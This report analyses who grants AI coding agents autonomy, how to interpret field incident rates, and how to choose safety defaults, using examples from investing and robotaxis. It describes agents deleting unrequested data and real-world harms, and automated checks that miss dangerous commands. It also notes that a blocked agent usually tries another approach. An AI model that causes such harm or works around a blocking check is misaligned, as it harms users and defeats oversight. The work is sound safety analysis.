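This doesn't fit the earlier argument that risk-tolerant people grant agents the most autonomy. Copying may appeal to anxious investors because following someone with a record of success seems safer. A cautious user could leave an agent unsupervised for the same reason, if its marketing made it sound more competent than the user.

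### Experts, novices and AI

In *Experts, Novices, and AI*, Zhao and Gao (2025) report an experiment in which people managing a portfolio could delegate to an AI. People with more expertise in the task delegated more effectively when uncertainty was high and less effectively when it was low. Novices gained more than experts from delegating under low uncertainty and could lose more under high uncertainty.

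One explanation is that experts trust their own judgement too much when the AI is reliable, as the tutors did when they rejected correct advice more often than untrained people. Knowing which decisions not to delegate becomes more valuable when conditions are less predictable. If so, a test on routine work could show novices delegating heavily and doing well, even if they would lose the most once conditions changed. An analyst should therefore compare users on unusual tasks as well as everyday ones.

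In a 2026 Opinium survey of 836 British retail investors, 54% had used AI to get information about investments, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Asking a chatbot which fund to buy gives it no autonomy, so the survey is more comparable to the free-advice experiment than to Wealthfront.

A brokerage that let clients connect an AI agent could study whether its worst investors gave their agents the most freedom, and whether they lost or gained by it. It would already have years of records on how each client invested alone, which would provide the independent measure of skill that the coding-agent studies lack.

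### Easy trading without delegation

Robinhood, an American brokerage, offered commission-free trading through a simple phone app. About half of its users were first-time investors. Their results show what can happen when a product attracts inexperienced people and removes the small obstacles that slow them down. The results are not evidence about who delegates, because users chose every trade themselves.

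Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*, found that Robinhood users were more likely than other retail investors to buy stocks that had caught their attention. Between 2018 and 2020, 35% of their net buying went into ten stocks, compared with 24% for retail investors in general. The stocks that gained the most new Robinhood holders each day, relative to how many they already had, returned 4.7% less than expected over the next 20 trading days. In the 45 most extreme cases, where the number of holders rose by at least 750% in a day, the shortfall was 19.6%.

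Inexperience could explain this by itself, but the app also contributed. It listed the 20 stocks whose prices had moved the most that day, up or down, among companies worth more than $300 million. Stocks just above that threshold attracted more Robinhood buyers than stocks just below it with similar price moves. The same users would presumably have bought less of those stocks if the list had left them out, so the list affected how they behaved, in addition to any selection in who used the app.

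Robinhood users as a whole did not clearly do worse than standard benchmarks. The heavy losses fell on those who bought during a buying rush. The data record only how many users held each stock, so they can't show whether those buyers were novices.

Auto-approve on an AI agent both removes friction, as Robinhood did, and hands over decisions, as Wealthfront does. A novice might lose money because the agent chose badly, or because the agent made it so easy to act on the novice's own bad idea. Better supervision of the agent would help only in the first case.

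### What pushes selection one way or the other

| Product | Who took it up | Who gained or lost | Direction of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers (Hackethal and colleagues) | Richer, older and more experienced clients | Advised clients earned less | Advantageous |
| Free advice (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Richer and more sophisticated clients | Few followed it; the least sophisticated had most to gain | Advantageous |
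| One-click portfolio tool (D’Acunto and colleagues) | Richer and more active clients | Poorly diversified clients gained; others paid more fees | Advantageous |
| Wealthfront after the cut (Reher and Sokolinski) | More middle-class customers, but not the poorest | Gains in a model, largest for over-55s | More adverse by wealth |
| Copy trading (Apesteguia and colleagues) | More risk-averse students | Took more risk; earned more by luck | Possibly adverse by risk tolerance |

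The evidence on minimum deposits is the clearest, because when one firm changed its minimum, its mix of customers shifted immediately. A high minimum keeps out people who can't afford a loss, but also many who would benefit. It is a crude test of skill, since a rich client may know nothing about investing.

Marketing can favour either adverse or advantageous selection. Commissions give advisers a reason to pursue large accounts, which favours advantageous selection. Robinhood drew in beginners, and gave new customers a free share that they revealed by scratching off an image like a lottery ticket. But the free-advice experiment produced advantageous selection even though the brokerage contacted people at random. An offer that people have to take up may attract those who already pay attention to their money. An autonomy setting that users have to find for themselves could also attract the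 more attentive ones, but a setting that is on by default would not.

Lowering the price of advice doesn't necessarily attract weaker investors, since 95% of clients turned down free advice. *Same bank, same clients but different pricing*, by Meyer, Loos and colleagues, examined a bank that began offering its brokerage clients a flat fee for trading mutual funds. Only 1.26% chose it, and they were mostly people who already used advice and were quicker to act than other clients. Among previously advised clients, those on the flat fee then sought and followed more advice, and their portfolios improved. Price may therefore affect how much people delegate more than who delegates.

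Suitability tests, such as the questionnaires on investing experience that EU rules require, should favour advantageous selection by screening out beginners. But they would not have screened out the experienced German investors whose advisers cost them money, and they might have excluded the poorly diversified investors whom software helped most.

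## Reading field incident rates

A brokerage can compare what each client earned before and after delegating. The developer of an AI agent more often starts with a field incident rate, the number of harmful events per session, action or user in real use. A lower rate in autonomous sessions than in sessions with manual approval does not necessarily mean that autonomy is safe, even if the developer has counted every event correctly.

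An analyst can guard against this mistake in five steps: define the incident, choose the denominator, find out who is in each group, adjust for the differences, and ask whether the rate will hold for new users.

### Defining the incident and the denominator

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that every monitoring question specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. For a coding agent, the question might be, "Of the sessions each month in which the agent could run shell commands, in how many did it destroy data that the user had not asked it to delete?" This count excludes failed tests, requested deletions, and dangerous commands that the user or an automated check blocked.

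A looser definition of an incident can produce a rate that mostly measures minor problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes of misalignment in 20,574 real coding sessions. In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and just 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. The study also counted an episode only if the developer objected to what the agent had done, so a developer who never noticed a problem would have no recorded episodes.

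The denominator matters as much. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per turn when developers used an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line, where they tend to delegate broader tasks. A turn can contain very different amounts of work, and developers who watch less closely have fewer chances to object, so the lower rate may not mean that people who delegate more have less trouble. Tang and colleagues also warn that the two groups used different agents for different tasks.

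Two reasonable denominators can lead to opposite conclusions. If an autonomous session causes twice as much harm as a manual one but finishes three times as many tasks, harm per session doubles while harm per task falls by a third. The rate per task is more useful to someone with a fixed list of jobs, and the rate per session to someone who will run the same number of sessions and get more done in each.

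### Who is in each group

Suppose the numbers of uncaught harms per 1,000 sessions are as follows:

| User | Manual approval | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 20 |
| Expert | 2 | 4 |

Autonomy doubles the harm rate for both kinds of user, from 2 to 4 for experts and from 10 to 20 for novices. But if experts run 90% of the autonomous sessions and novices run 90% of the manual ones, the field rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 for autonomy and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 for manual approval. Autonomy then appears to reduce harm by 39%, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

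If each mode accounts for half of all sessions, average harm is 7.4. Moving everyone to autonomous mode would raise it to 12, because novices account for half of all sessions and their rate would be 20. A developer who took the field rates at face value would instead expect average harm to fall to 5.6.

If novices instead run 90% of the autonomous sessions and experts run 90% of the manual ones, the field rates are 18.4 for autonomy and 2.8 for manual approval, so autonomy appears to multiply harm by more than six. A developer might expect withdrawing the autonomous mode to reduce average harm from 10.6 to 2.8, but it would only reduce it to 6.

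The field rates are still useful. An insurer that covers only the current autonomous users needs to know that their rate is 5.6, whatever the reason. But it would be a mistake to treat 5.6 as the effect of the mode.

### Harms that nobody reports

The example so far assumes that the developer knows about every harm. In practice, users may never notice some harms, and novices probably miss more than experts do. Suppose novices notice and report 25% of the harms they suffer, and experts report 80%. When novices run most of the autonomous sessions, the developer records about 4.8 harms per 1,000 autonomous sessions instead of 18.4, and about 1.7 per 1,000 manual sessions instead of 2.8. Autonomy now appears to nearly triple harm, which is closer to the true doubling than the 6.6-fold difference in the full counts, but the developer has missed about 70% of the harms.

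When experts run most of the autonomous sessions, the same reporting habits reverse the comparison, and the developer records 3.4 harms for autonomy and 2.4 for manual approval. Autonomy is in fact more dangerous, but it looks that way in these records only because the experts who use it report more of what goes wrong.

Reports also hide adverse selection. On manual approval, novices suffer five times as much harm as experts but report only about 1.6 times as much. A developer relying on reports would underestimate the difference in harm between novices and experts, and therefore how much it matters if novices grant the most autonomy.

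Comparing novices only with other novices helps if they report the same share of harms in both modes. They would then report 2.5 harms on manual approval and 5 on autonomy, still a doubling. But if autonomy halved the share they noticed, they would report 2.5 in both modes, and the doubling would be missing from the reports.

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting rates can at least calculate a range, an approach that *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends for incident data. If users in each mode report between 20% and 80% of harms, recorded rates of 4.8 and 1.7 are consistent with true rates of 6 to 24 for autonomy and about 2 to 8.5 for manual approval. The ranges overlap, so these reports alone can't show which mode has more harm.

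It is better to detect harm without relying on the user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used a program to scan projects for known security flaws before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 added lines when the agent had written at least 99% of the code, 0.15 when the developer and the agent had both contributed, and 0.12 when the developer had written everything.

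These figures don't depend on who notices a flaw, but developers still chose how much code to hand over. They didn't obviously stop supervising when they handed over all of it, since they pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts however the work was divided. Dividing by lines of code can also distort the comparison. The rate for all changes was 0.13, so if that figure pools every line, the code written almost entirely by agents was only a few percent of the total, even though it came from 41% of sessions. A few developers could have lowered the human rate by adding huge files, without writing safer code.

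### Adjusting for the mix

Standardization recalculates each group's rate as if both groups had the same mix of users. This is easy when the analyst has separate rates for novices and experts. If novices account for half of all sessions, the standardized rates are (20 + 4)/2 = 12 for autonomy and (10 + 2)/2 = 6 for manual approval, regardless of which users chose which mode.

Often only the totals are public. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, faced this problem with Tesla's quarterly safety reports. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, cars using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas whose drivers used only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the other group's miles, and freeways are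 safer.

Tesla didn't publish separate crash rates for each type of road, so Goodall borrowed a ratio from a study of 3,500 American drivers, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *r* is its rate on freeways, then

0.93*r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r* = 23.9

which gives about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Drivers in the larger study did 28% of their driving on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would have been 38.6. The same calculation moves the rate without Autopilot only from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters the average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot did worse.

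Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, only 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers that young crash nearly three times as often per mile as those aged 40 to 54. Adjusting to the national age mix raised Tesla drivers' crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but it can't explain the gap between driving with and without Autopilot, because Goodall had only one set of ages for all Tesla owners. Age could still account for some of the remaining 10% if older owners used Autopilot more.

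The method would work for agents too. If an outside study showed that novices suffer five times as much harm as experts, an analyst could split an overall autonomous rate of 5.6 into 4 for experts and 20 for novices, knowing only that experts ran 90% of the sessions. But the ratio has to be the same in both modes. Goodall had to assume that Autopilot didn't change how much riskier ordinary roads are than freeways, and the road-use figures came from just 28 cars, driven mostly around Boston.

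With records of individual sessions, the analyst can weight the sessions instead. When experts run 90% of the autonomous sessions, each of their sessions counts as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 of a session and each novice's counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5. The result is again 12, but it depends heavily on the small share of sessions run by novices. Out of 10,000 autonomous sessions, only 1,000 would be novices', with about 20 harms among them, so chance could move the weighted rate from about 8 to 16. If no novices used the mode, weighting couldn't estimate their rate of harm.

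Either method can adjust only for differences that someone has measured, which is why a lottery for access to the mode provides better evidence.

### Whether the rate will hold for new users

If novices ran half of the autonomous sessions instead of a tenth, the field rate would rise from 5.6 to 12 even if the agent stayed the same. A developer watching only the overall rate might blame the latest model. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that any claim about a system's safety includes the conditions in which it operates, so extending the claim to other conditions requires new evidence.

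This problem arose in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto-approve with the automated check would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. The safety data it had published came only from Claude Code. People who ask an app to tidy a shared folder may never have used a command line and may have no earlier versions of the files, so their incident rate could be higher than that of novice or expert programmers. It could also be lower, since people organizing documents rarely have access to a production database.

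The best guide to new users' incident rate is the rate among the existing users who most resemble them, such as people who joined in the past month or who have the autonomous mode only because they never changed the default. The rate also has to be recent, because one measured with last year's model may no longer apply.

### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto-approve and the automated check. This comparison is the closest thing to a published field rate of harm by level of autonomy.

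To produce these figures, a model scored each session for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, both from 0 to 10. Serious meant a severity of at least 7. The gap was present at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on where it drew the line. But several features of the comparison could bias it in either direction:

| Feature | Auto-approve looks too safe if | Auto-approve looks too dangerous if |
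|---|---|---|
| Users chose their mode | Careful users preferred it, or people switched to manual approval for dangerous work | People used it for their longest and riskiest jobs |
| Only flagged sessions count | The safety system flagged more harmless sessions under auto-approve | It flagged more harmless sessions under manual approval |
| Only accounts that had agreed to share data count | Their owners read prompts less carefully than other users | Their owners read prompts more carefully |
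| A model judged what users had asked for | Broad instructions at the start made later harm look requested | Clicking "approve" made harm look requested |

The flagging is the easiest of these to check. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, the two modes would be equally dangerous. But suppose the safety system flagged all 63 in each mode, along with enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 1,000 flagged manual sessions and 2,625 flagged auto-approve sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-approve sessions. Provided the system catches nearly all serious harm, auto-approve has the lower rate per session only if the system flags its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

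Users' choice of mode is harder to rule out. The E-value measures how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain a result. For a ratio *R* it is *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)), which is about 4.7 for 6.3/2.4. A trait could therefore explain the whole gap if it were 4.7 times as common among manual sessions and also made serious harm 4.7 times as likely. A trait that strong is conceivable. In the invented example, novices are nine times as common in one mode as in the other and suffer five times as much harm. Work on production systems might be such a trait, if people tend to approve that work by hand. The E-value doesn't cover bias from flagging, which could add to the problem.

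Some of the gap may also come from unreviewed commands. Under manual approval, users' saved rules let some commands run without a prompt, while the automated check ignores the broadest of those rules. A user who reads every command could therefore do better than the manual group did.

The experiment with paid testers makes it plausible that the check prevented some of the harm, because it blocked far more of the same dangerous commands than people did. But the flagged sessions don't show how large the benefit is, or that autonomy is safe without the check. Anthropic didn't give a rate for sessions with prompts off and no check.

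### Robotaxis, where riders can't choose

Riders in a driverless taxi don't decide how closely to supervise it, so careless riders can't end up in the less supervised cars. This removes the kind of selection that makes AI agents' incident rates hard to interpret. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

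Waymo adjusts the human crash rate before comparing it with its own. It weights the rate by where in a city its cars drive, and it corrects for under-reporting, because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Without the under-reporting correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Even the adjusted rate describes the average driver, so a rider who would otherwise have driven sober and carefully gets a smaller reduction in risk.

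A company could not have made this calculation from the government's crash reports alone. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, not how often either crashes. The same approach could work for agents. If people reported all kinds of incident equally, and deletions made up 40% of autonomous agents' incidents but 20% of supervised agents', autonomy would seem to increase deletions relative to other incidents, though total harm might still have fallen.

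### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents, which collect news stories and other reports, have no denominator. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a raw count combines how often people report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. The count can double because twice as many people use agents or because journalists have become interested in them.

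Even the count can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries each described many cases, so the estimated number of harms that year was between about 10,000 and 110,000.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant database for autonomy, built from 487 public records. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took an action, real harm occurred in 8% of cases where a person had to approve important actions and 54% of cases where the agent was fully autonomous. This looks like strong evidence against autonomy.

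However, most of the difference comes from how cases become public. Security researchers often demonstrate attacks on supervised agents without hurting anyone, and the database records each demonstration as a case without harm. Of the 25 records with required approval, 23 were demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures. When Kumar and colleagues used the full database and gave every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for simple assistants, 41% with required approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These figures are also uncertain, because only three records with required approval in the full database came from outside research and disclosure. Even with thousands of records, they would be shares of published cases and wouldn't measure the risk of using an agent.

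Incident databases also share the news media's bias towards spectacular losses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases rely on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The reports rarely include details needed to analyse adverse selection, such as the user's experience or whether they had backups. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools, which developers usually keep private.

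Field incident rates are still useful for deciding what to measure. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examined 199 reported incidents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. No attacker was involved in 62 of these, and the most common harm was lost data, which occurred in 32. A developer who tested only for attacks would miss most of the harmful incidents. But researchers and companies choose what to disclose, so the proportions may differ among unreported harms.

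### What developers should publish

Developers currently publish little of this. The AI Agent Index reviewed 30 leading agents using information available at the end of 2025. It found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and that security incidents or concerns had been published for only five, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

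Some published figures also sound more informative about harm than they are. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox in a sample of the company's internal use. That rate measures how rarely the reviewer blocks the agent. OpenAI tests safety separately on artificial cases because its staff's use contains too few dangerous ones.

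Rates without counts are also hard to check. In January 2023, Tesla merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot and revised its past crash rates. A combined rate should fall between the two rates that go into it, but *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that the combined rate was higher than both in 8 of 11 quarters. Tesla had said it was correcting errors, such as double-counted crashes, but without the numbers of crashes and miles, nobody outside the company could tell what had caused the discrepancy.

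For agents, the most useful disclosures would be:

| What to publish | What an analyst could do with it |
|---|---|
| The definition of an incident, with past figures recalculated if it changes | Compare one period with another |
| Harmful events, sessions, actions and completed tasks in each mode | Calculate rates with different denominators |
| The same counts by users' experience, type of work and whether they chose the mode | Standardize, and see who grants the most autonomy |
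| The share of sessions flagged in each mode, and a check of random unflagged ones | Correct for flagging and under-reporting |
| Dangerous actions that users or automated checks blocked | Separate agents' mistakes from failures of supervision |
| How much users recovered, and at what cost | Test whether heavy delegators can absorb a failure |

The sample of unflagged sessions has to be large. If the safety system flags 1% of sessions and 6.3% of those contain serious harm, flagged sessions account for 0.63 harmful sessions per 1,000. If a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions contained no harm, the true rate among unflagged sessions could still be as high as about 1 per 1,000, so most of the harm could be in unflagged sessions. Finding none in 30,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1 per 1,000. A sample of this size is practical because a model can do the grading, though people should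 check some of its judgements.

Developers have the best data on their agents, but they also have an interest in the result. Waymo partly addresses this problem by publishing the identification numbers of the crashes it counts, so that outsiders can look them up in government records. Coding sessions have no such public record, and users' code is often confidential, so an independent auditor would have to examine a sample in private. Existing laws won't produce incident rates. As Mengesha and colleagues describe them, California's and New York's reporting rules for the largest AI developers cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so an agent that deletes a freelancer's files would not normally qualify. The rules also don't require developers to make their reports public.

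## Choosing safety defaults

An agent's safety default is the level of autonomy and the safeguards that apply when a user changes nothing. Developers have to choose one, usually before anyone has measured incident rates well enough to say which setting is best. Many users never change the default, and those users may also be the worst at noticing failures.

### Who keeps a default

Some of the best evidence on defaults comes from American workplace pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001) found that far more employees joined a company's pension plan when enrollment was automatic, and that many kept the contribution rate and fund the company had chosen. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *For Better or for Worse*, found that half of automatically enrolled participants still had both the default rate and the default fund after three years. The low rate and conservative fund roughly offset the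 gain in average savings from higher participation. Savings did rise among the lowest savers, who would otherwise have stayed out of the plan.

Across 58 studies of defaults, with about 74,000 participants, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large. But several of the studies found no clear effect, and two found an effect in the opposite direction.

Less experienced people seem to keep defaults more often. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) used a survey of American households that included 753 people whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a retirement plan. Of these, 45% had kept the default contribution and 48% the default investments. People with less education, lower incomes or lower-status jobs were more likely to keep the defaults, as were people who didn't handle their household's investments. In experiments where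 the choices had right and wrong answers, helpful defaults narrowed the gap between people with low and high financial literacy, while harmful ones left it wide.

This evidence isn't settled. Mrkva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experience and education made no difference, and *Nudgeability*, a 2021 review, reports very little evidence on whether disadvantaged people respond more to such design choices. None of these studies involved AI agents. Novices might leave a permission setting alone because they don't understand it, or change it because they are tired of prompts.

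If novices keep defaults more often than experts, the default can determine which group grants more autonomy. Suppose 90% of novices and 60% of experts keep whatever setting they get, and the rest switch to the other one. The harm rates below come from the earlier example, in which autonomy without a check doubles harm for everyone.

| Default | Novices on high autonomy | Experts on high autonomy | Harms per 1,000 novice sessions | Harms per 1,000 expert sessions |
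|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 10% | 40% | 11 | 2.8 |
| High autonomy | 90% | 60% | 19 | 3.2 |

Selection is advantageous under the first default and adverse under the second, even though users' skill and risk tolerance are the same in both cases. Novices bear almost all of the added harm. Anthropic's figures on experience and auto-approve date from when manual approval was the default, so the pattern may not hold now that the default has changed.

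### How Claude Code changed its default

Claude Code originally required manual approval by default, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic added an automated check as an option. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained how developers could turn it on, but Anthropic left it off by default in the desktop app.

By August the approval rate had reached 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands. Anthropic took the figure as a sign that many people approved commands by reflex, and changed the default on most individual and team plans to auto-approve with the check from 14 August. Anyone who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. In October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

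Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. By late November, according to Anthropic, the check was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Manual approval is still the default for organizations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for scripts that run the agent without a person present. In those scripts, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

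The new default occasionally blocks harmless actions. In a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, an early version of the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. When blocked, the agent usually tries another approach. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Some customers follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who relies on the check for ordinary work but verifies each action by hand on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose which customer stories to publish, so they don't show how many users switch to manual review for high-stakes work.

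### What prompts add to the check

Anthropic's test with planted commands shows how much a developer would gain by keeping the prompts as well as the check. Each of the 1,053 dangerous commands went to one paid tester and to the check:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

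Prompts and the check together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped six fewer (89.0%), and prompts alone stopped 800 fewer.

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, where refusals would have been most useful. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A command that a classifier misses may look harmless to a person too. If people and the check made independent mistakes, prompts would be expected to catch 16 of the commands that the check missed, but they caught six.

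A user who catches more than 89% of such commands alone would miss more by relying on the check instead. Nobody has measured how many users catch that many. The threshold may be lower for real overreaches, at 83%, because the check let through 17% of them in its early test.

A very careful user does best by combining the check with their own review. Someone who catches 95% of dangerous commands, including 95% of those the check misses, would let through 5% alone and about 0.6% with the check. Claude Code partly allows this combination, because users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands while the check handles the rest.

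Whether those prompts are worth reading depends on how much a failure would cost. Take the strong supervisor from the earlier example, who catches 80% of harmful actions and whose time costs $0.25 per review. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, reviewing is worthwhile when a failure would cost more than about $310. Once the check has removed 89% of the harmful actions, that threshold rises to about $2,800. For a supervisor who catches 20%, it rises from $1,250 to about $11,300. These thresholds are a good reason to prompt users about production databases and leave routine commands to the check.

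### Defaults in other coding agents

Other developers have chosen different defaults. By June 2026, Cursor's default was an automated check by a classifier, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). With sandboxing on, Cursor sends shell commands to the classifier if they need more access than the sandbox allows.

In OpenAI's Codex, the agent works freely inside its sandbox and asks before acting outside it. By default the user answers those requests, but an automated reviewer can do so instead. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends that users of the ChatGPT desktop app start by answering requests themselves for most tasks. They have to enable the reviewer or full access in the app's settings before they can select it. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* likewise recommends the editor's default confirmation dialogs to people who are learning what the agent does or working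 on something sensitive.

OpenAI's own staff tend to give agents more autonomy than the company's default does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April, most internal use of the Codex desktop app relied on the automated reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, and the agent had to stop and ask the user in only three cases.

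Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argued in March 2026 that AI-based checks are unpredictable by nature, and that agents should instead run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access. A sandbox protects a novice as well as an expert. OpenAI's sample suggests that a sandbox can contain most of an agent's work, at least at a software company, which leaves far fewer decisions to the AI-based check.

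Users can also change a default without intending to. In mid-2026, Cursor's prompt to approve a single command included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Anyone who clicked Run without unticking it changed the standing setting, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux complained that this violated consent, and Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge".

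People who approve without reading are the most likely to miss such a box. The design therefore gives more autonomy to careless users, even if none of them wanted it. The new mode does come with a check. An analyst who treated the setting as a choice would mistake these users for people who had decided to delegate more.

### Who gains and who bears the burden

Camerer and colleagues (2003) proposed a criterion for such decisions called asymmetric paternalism. A good policy greatly helps people who would otherwise make mistakes and costs little to people who wouldn't. If *p* is the share of sessions run by the first group, *B* their average gain per session and *C* the average cost per session to everyone else, a default does more good than harm when

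*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose a check reduces harm under high autonomy to 5 per 1,000 sessions for novices and 3 for experts, compared with 10 and 2 under manual approval. If users keep the default as often as before, changing it from manual approval to checked autonomy reduces novices' harm from 9.5 to 5.5 and raises experts' from 2.4 to 2.6. The change reduces total harm as long as novices run more than about 5% of sessions. Experts who prefer manual approval can switch back to it.

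The main options differ in who pays for the protection:

| Default | Who gains most | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic backups and undo | People without backups | Almost nobody, apart from storage costs |
| Spending limits | People with little savings | People who make large purchases |
| Autonomy that widens with use | Novices in their first weeks | Skilled newcomers |
| Competence tests | Weak supervisors doing risky work | Everyone who has to take the test, and people it wrongly excludes |
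| Administrator control | Employers and colleagues | Employees with unusual work |

Backups come closest to fully meeting the criterion. Before each session, the agent could save a copy of the user's files somewhere it can't reach during the session. Users without their own backups could then restore lost files about as quickly as everyone else, and it would matter much less which group delegated more.

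Users may not ask for ways to limit or undo an agent's mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability and only 19% mentioned such safeguards. Agent developers can also make individual actions safer. For instance, Claude Code's check now looks for unsaved work in a project before evaluating a command that could discard it.

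Restoring a backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so the default for such actions has to be to block them or ask first. A platform engineer at Garner Health, one of the companies in Vorwerck's article, set the check to never approve a message to another person.

**Spending limits** guard against unwanted purchases, which backups can't reverse either. A default limit of $200 per purchase would have stopped the unwanted $2,000 sofa. The limit should also apply to the monthly total, or an agent could make ten purchases of $190. Users who need more could raise the limit, but the change would take effect the next day so that nobody raises it in a hurry.

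**Graduated autonomy** has a precedent in graduated driver licensing, under which teenagers first drive with a supervisor, then alone with limits on night driving and passengers, and finally without those limits. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared American states over about two decades. Under strong programs, 16-year-olds had about a quarter fewer fatal crashes than under no program, but 18-year-olds had about 12% more. Some teenagers may have waited until they were too old for the rules to apply, and so started with less practice. Users could similarly avoid an agent's restrictions by moving to a competitor that has none.

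An agent's developer would also need a good measure of when a user is ready. Time spent with the product and a record without incidents are both poor measures. If novices suffer 10 uncaught harms per 1,000 sessions and experts suffer 2, about 60% of novices and 90% of experts will get through their first 50 sessions without any. After 500 sessions, almost no novices would still have a clean record, but 63% of experts would have lost theirs too. Unnoticed failures would also make novices' records look better than they are.

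**Competence tests** separate strong supervisors from weak ones faster. If strong supervisors catch 80% of dangerous commands and weak ones catch 20%, then 94% of the strong and 6% of the weak would pass a test that requires catching at least three of five harmless imitations of such commands. The developer should plant the imitations during ordinary work.

Such a test could also cover a user's ability to bear losses. EU rules require firms that give investment advice to ask clients about this as well as about their knowledge. Clients who buy without advice face a weaker test. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn them, but they can usually still buy it. An agent could likewise ask when a user last restored a file from a backup, and warn people who never have.

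Requiring users to pass a test before they give an agent more autonomy can exclude the people who would gain most, as a high minimum deposit did at Wealthfront. The developer can avoid much of this exclusion by restricting dangerous actions instead of the whole agent. Someone who fails the test could still let the agent work unsupervised on a copy of a project. Adding permission prompts would be the wrong response to a failed test, because the user has just shown that they can't judge such prompts.

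**Administrator control** makes most sense when an employer bears the loss, because it can limit moral hazard. GitHub has added a setting that stops employees from skipping permission prompts in some versions of its Copilot agent (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). In VS Code, an organization can set the default for new sessions (*Manage approvals and permissions*).

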